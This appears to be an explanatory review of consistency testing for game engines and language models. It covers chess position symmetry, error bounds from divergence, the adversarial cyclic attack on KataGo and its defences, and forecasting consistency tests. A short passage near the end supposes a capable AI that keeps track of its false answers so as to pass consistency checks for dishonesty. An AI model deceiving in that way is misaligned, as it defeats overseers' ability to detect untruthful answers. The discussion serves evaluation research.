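Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, and it did poorly on accuracy and stability. Reasoning may still have helped, because Gemini differs from the other models in many other ways. It also returned no answer to 144 queries because it reached its output length limit. For Grok, the researchers chose the version without reasoning after the reasoning version used 33,107 tokens to produce a 123-token answer. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a tester would need to run one model on the same pairs with reasoning on and off.

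In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared GPT-5's moves in familiar and unfamiliar positions, although the positions were not equivalent pairs. They gave the model three sets of 500 positions: common ones from master games, unfamiliar ones reached by random moves, and boards with randomly placed pieces. They used Stockfish to measure how many centipawns each move lost, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 50 to 12 on common positions and from about 850 to 299 on random boards.

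In March 2026, the researchers tested two newer models at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash chose illegal moves in 0.2% of common positions, 8.2% of positions reached by random moves and 51.6% of random boards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. These figures include answers that were not valid chess notation, which made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers. Even if all of Claude's invalid answers came from random boards, it would have chosen a properly written but illegal move on about 29% of those boards.

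### The same position in a different notation

A tester can also describe the same position in a different notation. *ChessQA* (2025) argues that language models have almost certainly seen standard notations such as FEN and move lists during training. Testers can therefore compare a model's evaluations across these notations without using the unusual boards that rotation produces.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) explains that a list of legal moves from the starting position leads to exactly one position. Different lists can also lead to the same position. The openings 1.d4 e6 2.c4 Nf6 and 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6 produce the same FEN, so a tester can use them to check whether move order affects a model's evaluation.

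FEN leaves out earlier positions, so a move list and a FEN string are equivalent only if those positions don't affect whether a player can claim a draw by repetition. The moves may also reveal how strong the players are, so a model that predicts the result between those players, rather than the value under perfect play, could reasonably give different answers for the two formats.

Ordinary prose is even less exact. A description might mention a strong attack and an extra pawn but omit a castling right or the square of a rook, so many positions could fit it. *Beyond Accuracy* avoided this by using a computer-generated description that listed every piece, the castling rights, any en passant square and the move counters. This description contained the same information as the FEN, but only the prose prompt included an instruction to reconstruct the board mentally, which could itself have changed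 the answer.

In this test, the share of pairs within 300 centipawns ranged from 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 97.4% for GPT-5.1. The positions came from the first 8 to 20 plies of Lichess games, when the two sides are often nearly level. A model that answered +30 every time would have passed every pair, so the high shares are only weak evidence of understanding.

Other studies measured the effect of notation on play. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o4-mini with low reasoning performed 15% better when it received the board as a diagram in plain letters instead of chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN. The same changes made little difference to Grok 3 Mini. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with different notations for the moves. The models did markedly better with the notation used in chess books, such as Nf3, than with the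 UCI form g1f3, probably because the book notation is more common in their training data. These results do not show how often a model's evaluations of a single position disagree.

### Memorised patterns or misread text?

The answers to the rotated boards give direct evidence that the models misread some of the boards. The six models gave no evaluation in 1,367 of 3,000 queries on rotated boards, compared with 355 for the same boards before rotation. Of those 1,367 answers, 1,324 described the legal position as illegal or impossible, and 818 of these stated that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour.

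The increase suggests that the models struggled when pieces stood in unusual places. The rotation put the white king on the seventh or eighth rank in 444 of the 500 positions, whereas a colour swap keeps White's pieces on White's side of the board. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat evaluated 71% to 77% of the colour-swapped pairs consistently, even though a colour swap also reverses the order of the ranks and switches the case of every piece letter. The amount of text that changed therefore does not fully explain the increase. The missing pawns cannot explain it either, because the original boards had no pawns. The comparison with colour swaps is limited because the two tests used different kinds of position.

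Misreading and memorisation may be compatible explanations. A model that has learned that the white king usually appears near the end of a FEN string may misread a string with the king near the beginning. The prompt could have made this worse, because it instructed the models to check for illegal positions first and listed multiple kings as the first example.

These checks were unreliable. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, returned no evaluation for about 53% of the legal pawnless boards (originals and rotations combined) and 56% of a separate set of 500 illegal positions, so its refusals hardly distinguished legal from illegal positions.

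A tester could describe the rotated boards in prose to find out whether the FEN string or the position itself causes the inconsistent evaluations. If a model evaluated the boards consistently in prose but not in FEN, the string would be the main obstacle. If it failed in both, the unusual position would be a more likely cause. *Beyond Accuracy* used prose descriptions only for positions from ordinary openings.

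A tester could also ask the model to list the pieces before evaluating the position. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking identified the pieces in FEN strings accurately, but their play still had considerable room for improvement. A correct list would therefore rule out the simplest kind of misreading, but it would not show that the model can judge the position.

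The results from Pleiss and colleagues leave the same question open. They consider illegal moves their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise, since the rules are identical on every board. But they provided positions only in FEN, so some illegal moves may have come from misreading. Random boards may also be harder in other ways, such as when the player to move is in check, which makes most moves illegal.

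Forced moves would test consistency with less interference from unfamiliar geometry, because both positions can come from normal play. *Beyond Accuracy* included 500 positions with only one legal move, but the models evaluated only the position before the move. The paper compared their answers with Stockfish's. Having the models also evaluate the position after the move would have made this a strict consistency test.

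### Comparing moves in tic-tac-toe

*Beyond Accuracy* did not ask for moves. A tester who asks for them has to transform the chosen move along with the board before comparing answers. For example, if the squares of a tic-tac-toe board are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row, a clockwise quarter-turn moves square 1 at the top left to square 3 at the top right. A model that chooses 1 on the original board should therefore choose 3 on the rotated board. If it answers 1 both times, it has chosen moves that do not correspond, even though its answers look identical.

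In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) applied this test to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, after training it to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so they could calculate the best moves for all of them.

In a second experiment, Nagar and Tan kept all rotated and reflected versions of a position together, either in the training set or in the test set. Most positions have eight such versions, so an ordinary random split would have revealed little about memorisation. If 80% of all positions go into training, the chance that a test position has none of its seven other versions in the training set is about 0.2⁷, or 1 in 78,000.

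The model chose corresponding moves in 56.7% of equivalent pairs from the training set and 57.7% of pairs it had never seen. Some positions have several equally good moves, so a mismatch is not always a mistake. But when each position in a pair has a single best move, a mismatch means at least one answer is wrong, and the rates for these pairs were only 60.0% and 62.7%.

These rates are still higher than independent answers would produce. With the random split, the model found the move in about 62% of test positions that had a single best move. If its successes on two equivalent boards were independent, it would find both moves in about 39% of pairs, but it chose corresponding moves in 60.5%. The model may have learned part of the symmetry, or some positions may be easy in every orientation.

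The model's inconsistency across orientations also does not mean that it had memorised the training positions, because what it had learned carried over to new ones. It found a best move 71.9% of the time when whole groups of equivalent positions were new to it, compared with 72.9% for training positions.

The model's accuracy also depended heavily on how the text presented the board, even in a game with only nine squares. Accuracy fell from 73% with a prose description to 44% with a board drawn in text characters. Replacing X and O with random symbols caused a smaller drop.

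## What a divergence rate shows about errors, and what it misses

When a program evaluates equivalent positions differently, the difference sets a minimum on the size of its error. The actual error can be much larger, because the program can misjudge every version of a position in the same way.

### The smallest error that fits a divergence

Suppose a program gives two equivalent positions the scores a and b, stated from the same side, and t is their common true value. By the triangle inequality,

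|a - b| ≤ |a - t| + |b - t|.

If two equivalent positions get scores a and b, the errors in those scores add up to at least |a - b|, so the larger error is at least |a - b| / 2. For scores of 0.5 and 0.1, at least one is wrong by 0.2 or more. If the true value is 0.3, both are wrong by exactly 0.2. If it is 0.1, the second score is correct and the first is wrong by 0.4. If it is -1, the errors are 1.5 and 1.1, both far larger than the 0.2 minimum.

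By the same reasoning, a divergence rate implies a minimum error rate. If a share r of the pairs diverge by more than d, at least one evaluation in each of those pairs is wrong by more than d/2, so at least r/2 of all the evaluations are wrong by that much. When Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network, 0.9% of 400,000 colour swaps diverged by more than 0.5 in expected score. At least 3,600 of the 800,000 evaluations were therefore wrong by more than 0.25.

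The test does not show which of the two positions received the wrong score. This matters little for colour swaps in chess programs, since both positions are ordinary middle games, but it matters more for language models, which may score only the rotated boards incorrectly.

### What counts as wrong

If the true value of a position is its result under perfect play, it can only be -1, 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 is then wrong by at least 0.5, and a tester can show this from one position. Comparing it with a score of 0.1 for an equivalent position proves nothing more, because both positions could be draws. Comparing scores of 0.9 and 0.1 is more informative. Either score could be within 0.1 of the true value, but equivalent positions have the same true value, so one of the scores must be wrong by at least 0.9.

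A score of 0.5 can be reasonable, since no program can solve most chess positions. Fluri and colleagues treat Leela's score as a prediction of the expected result under optimal play, so 0.5 might mean that the position is equally likely to be a win or a draw. Now suppose a search finds a forced mate on one board and returns 1, but misses it on the mirror image and returns 0.3. The 0.3 may be a sensible forecast given what the search found on that board, but the program could have made a better one, because the rules guarantee that the mate exists on both boards.

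If a program forecasts a and b for two equivalent positions whose true value is t, replacing both forecasts with their average lowers their mean squared error by (a - b)² / 4. This holds whatever t is, so a divergence always shows that the program's forecasts could have been more accurate, even when the true value is unknown.

On a third reading, the score predicts results between particular players, and t can differ between the two positions. Leela's network learns from the results of Leela's own games. If Leela played some positions better than their mirror images, the average results would differ, and a network that predicted the difference correctly would fail the symmetry test. The weakness would then be in Leela's play rather than in the prediction. The error bound applies only if t is the same for both positions, which the rules guarantee for perfect play but not for games between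 imperfect players.

### Splitting the error in two

With more than two equivalent positions, the mean squared error splits into a part that the test can measure and a part that it cannot. Let s₁, …, sₖ be the program's scores for k equivalent positions, m their average and t the true value. Each error is the sum of two differences:

sᵢ - t = (sᵢ - m) + (m - t).

Squaring this and averaging over the k positions gives

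average of (sᵢ - t)² = average of (sᵢ - m)² + (m - t)².

The cross term disappears because the differences sᵢ - m add up to zero. The first term on the right is the spread, which the tester can calculate from the scores alone. The second is the shared error, which depends on the unknown t.

In the earlier example of averaging over symmetries, four versions of a position score 0.5 and four score 0.1, so the average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04. Averaging does not remove the shared error, which depends on the true result.

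| True result | Spread | Shared error | Mean squared error | Spread as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win (1) | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 8% |
| Draw (0) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 31% |
| Loss (-1) | 0.04 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 2% |

The test gives the same result in all three cases. The spread is a lower limit on the mean squared error, so it can be used to prove that a program is inaccurate but not to estimate how inaccurate it is.

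The revised *Beyond Accuracy* defines a consistency error as the average squared difference between the original position's score and the score of each version. In the example, half the differences are 0 and half are 0.4, so the consistency error is 0.08, twice the spread. This factor of two holds on average if the tester is equally likely to start from any of the versions. Half the consistency error is then also a lower limit on the mean squared error.

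A program that scores every position as a draw (0) has no spread. Its mean squared error equals the share of positions that are won or lost, so the error is 0.5 if half of them are. A second program that scores a won position 0.9 on one board and 0.7 on an equivalent board has a mean squared error of only 0.05 there, against 1 for the constant program, but only the second program can fail a symmetry test. Tests based on forced moves, recommended moves and stronger pieces also miss the constant program, because a score of 0 before and after satisfies all three relations. A tester can catch it with a few positions whose results are known, such as one with a checkmate in one move.

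### Errors that do not depend on orientation

Real programs can have large shared errors too. *Impartial Games* (2022) presents chess positions in which Leela has difficulty finding the winning move because the solution depends on parity (whether some number is odd or even). Reflecting the board does not change the parity, so Leela may make the same mistake on both boards.

*Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela missed a forced mate after searching 60 million nodes. The search used 92.5% of those nodes on a capture and only 7.4% on the check that starts the mate. Leela found the mate only when the researchers played the first move for it, and then needed 5.5 million more nodes. A colour swap would probably not have revealed this error, because Leela converts the swapped position into nearly the same network input, so its search would likely give too few nodes to the same check.

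The best-known example comes from Go, where a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to defeat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring.

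This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

A ring remains a ring under all eight symmetries of the board, so KataGo may misjudge it in every orientation. By default, KataGo evaluates positions in random orientations during a search, so if only a few orientations caused the error, correct evaluations in the others should have offset it. If Wang and colleagues left this setting on, the fact that their attack worked even when KataGo searched with ten million visits suggests that most orientations were affected. Comparing the network's eight separate scores for cyclic positions would show which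 ones are.

A recommended-move test has a better chance of exposing the problem. KataGo typically estimated its probability of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate dropped only one move before the capture, which corresponds to a fall in expected score from about 0.98 to nearly -1. But the tester would need positions in which a large ring was already in danger, and these are rare in ordinary games. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

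### Defences against the cyclic attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from cyclic positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the work on the website of the research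 organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic training positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic training positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic training positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| More training positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
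| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. This weakness involves the game's history as well as the arrangement of the stones.

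The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and some new attacks worked only when KataGo's search was short. But the defences protected KataGo much better against attacks it had trained on than against new ones, even when a human would have found the new attack just as easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

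### Does divergence predict bad moves?

A divergence rate would be more useful if it also predicted the errors that the test misses. Comparisons between whole programs give mixed evidence on whether it does. Leela becomes stronger and more consistent when it searches more nodes, and the language models with the most accurate evaluations were also among the most stable. Across different designs, however, Fluri and colleagues conclude that consistency does not necessarily correlate with playing strength. For example, Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation was more consistent than its neural network in most tests at equal strength.

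For individual positions, the evidence is mainly examples such as Re8, the losing move that Leela recommended. The studies of Leela and Stockfish discussed here do not measure how often a divergence accompanies a bad move, or how many bad moves occur without one. A large divergence can leave the choice of move unchanged. A program can also choose the same losing move on both boards with no divergence.

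Endgame tablebases would allow a direct test. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them to judge human moves. A tester could take pawnless positions with at most seven pieces, turn off the program's access to tablebases, and have it evaluate all eight versions of each position. The tablebase would then show the error in each score and whether the chosen move changed the result.

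The spread is part of the mean squared error, so the two would be correlated even if the spread contained no information about anything else. The tester can instead check whether positions with a large spread also have a large shared error, by comparing the average of the eight scores with the tablebase result. The tester should also compare positions of similar difficulty, because complicated positions might produce both more divergences and more bad moves. In that case, the number of pieces or the closeness of the evaluation might predict mistakes as well as divergences do.

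For positions outside the tablebases, a deeper search can serve as the reference. It is less reliable, since it may share the errors of the shallower search. In the mate puzzle, even a search of 60 million nodes would have given the wrong answer.

### Training to pass the test

Reducing a program's divergence rate does not necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose a program scores two equivalent won positions at 0.9 and 0.1, when the correct score for both is 1. Its mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41. If training lowers the first score to 0.1, the divergence disappears, but the error rises to 0.81.

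Fluri and colleagues looked at a similar problem in their study of forecasting. They wanted to know whether making a language model more consistent on one test would also help on others. They wrote or collected 380 questions about future events, with 1,220 variants, and used four tests:

- **Negation.** The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 1. The violation is |P(A) - (1 - P(not A))|.
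- **Paraphrasing.** This is the test described earlier, in which four wordings of a question should receive the same probability.
- **Monotonicity.** Forecasts for successive years must move in the right direction. A forecast of the men's 100-metre record, for example, must not get slower.
- **Bayes' rule.** P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the probability that A and B both happen. The violation is the square root of the absolute difference.

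Fluri and colleagues counted a violation above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had fewer strong violations than GPT-3.5-turbo on all four tests, but the improvement was smallest for Bayes' rule, where the rate fell from 68.6% to 58.8%. The researchers suggest that complicated tests may continue to expose errors as models improve. The Bayes' rule rate is high partly because the violation is the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 0.04 gives a violation of 0.2, whereas the negation test requires a difference of 0.2 between the probabilities. The rates for the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

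Fluri and colleagues then wrote a prompt that told the model to work out the opposite of each question first and answer both together, so it would answer the same pair whichever question it received. The table shows the share of strong violations before and after this change.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrasing | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
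| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 nearly passed the negation test with the new prompt, but its results on the other two tests got worse. The Bayes test had only 51 sets of questions, so the increase in violations from 58.8% to 68.6% is a net change of five sets, which Fluri and colleagues do not consider significant. The same prompt reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's violations on the Bayes test. These results are weak evidence that improving one kind of consistency harms another, but they show that an improvement on one test does not always carry over to the others.

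With a second prompt, the models had to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that version. This resembles converting a chess position to a standard orientation, which a program can do by an exact rule, but the language models did not always rewrite equivalent questions in the same way. The rate of paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 14.4% for GPT-4 and from 30.8% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

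A tester can reduce the risk of being misled by keeping some relations out of training. If developers train a network on rotated boards, for instance, forced moves provide a more independent test. If the developers then use the forced-move results to choose between versions of the network, that test will gradually lose its independence too.

### The case for testing superhuman systems this way

Fluri and colleagues use chess programs as a stand-in for future systems with superhuman abilities in other fields. Match results or later events can show how well such a system performs overall, but they can't identify a bad decision in advance. A tester can run a consistency test before anyone knows the outcome.

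Their legal experiments apply the idea to decisions that people disagree about. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. One can see the problem without knowing the right bail decision. The model was much more consistent here than in forecasting, and Fluri and colleagues think this is because each case had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule. They also point out that its decisions were not necessarily legally correct.

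They also suggest that consistency tests might help detect dishonest answers, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption would not hold for a capable system that kept track of its false answers. Such a system would pass because its answers agreed with each other, as would a chess program that made the same large error in equivalent positions.

Directed search becomes more important as systems improve and inconsistencies become rarer. In another legal experiment, a smaller language model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. Fluri and colleagues then used the model's internal weights to find the fact that most influenced its prediction, and rewording that fact reversed half of its predictions of no violation. This kind of search requires access to the model's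 internals, which companies often do not provide.

Finding valid relations is also harder outside games. It follows from the rules of chess that a position and its colour swap have the same value, but there is no comparable way to prove that two wordings of a question mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand and acknowledge that they may have missed some that differed in meaning.

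Forecasts can also cause difficulty by influencing the events they describe. Suppose a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail. Customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas a prediction that the bank is safe might have kept it open. Forecasts of a 95% and a 5% chance of failure could then each be accurate if published, so the difference between them would not prove that either was wrong. Chess does not have this problem, because a position's value under perfect play does not depend on a program's prediction.
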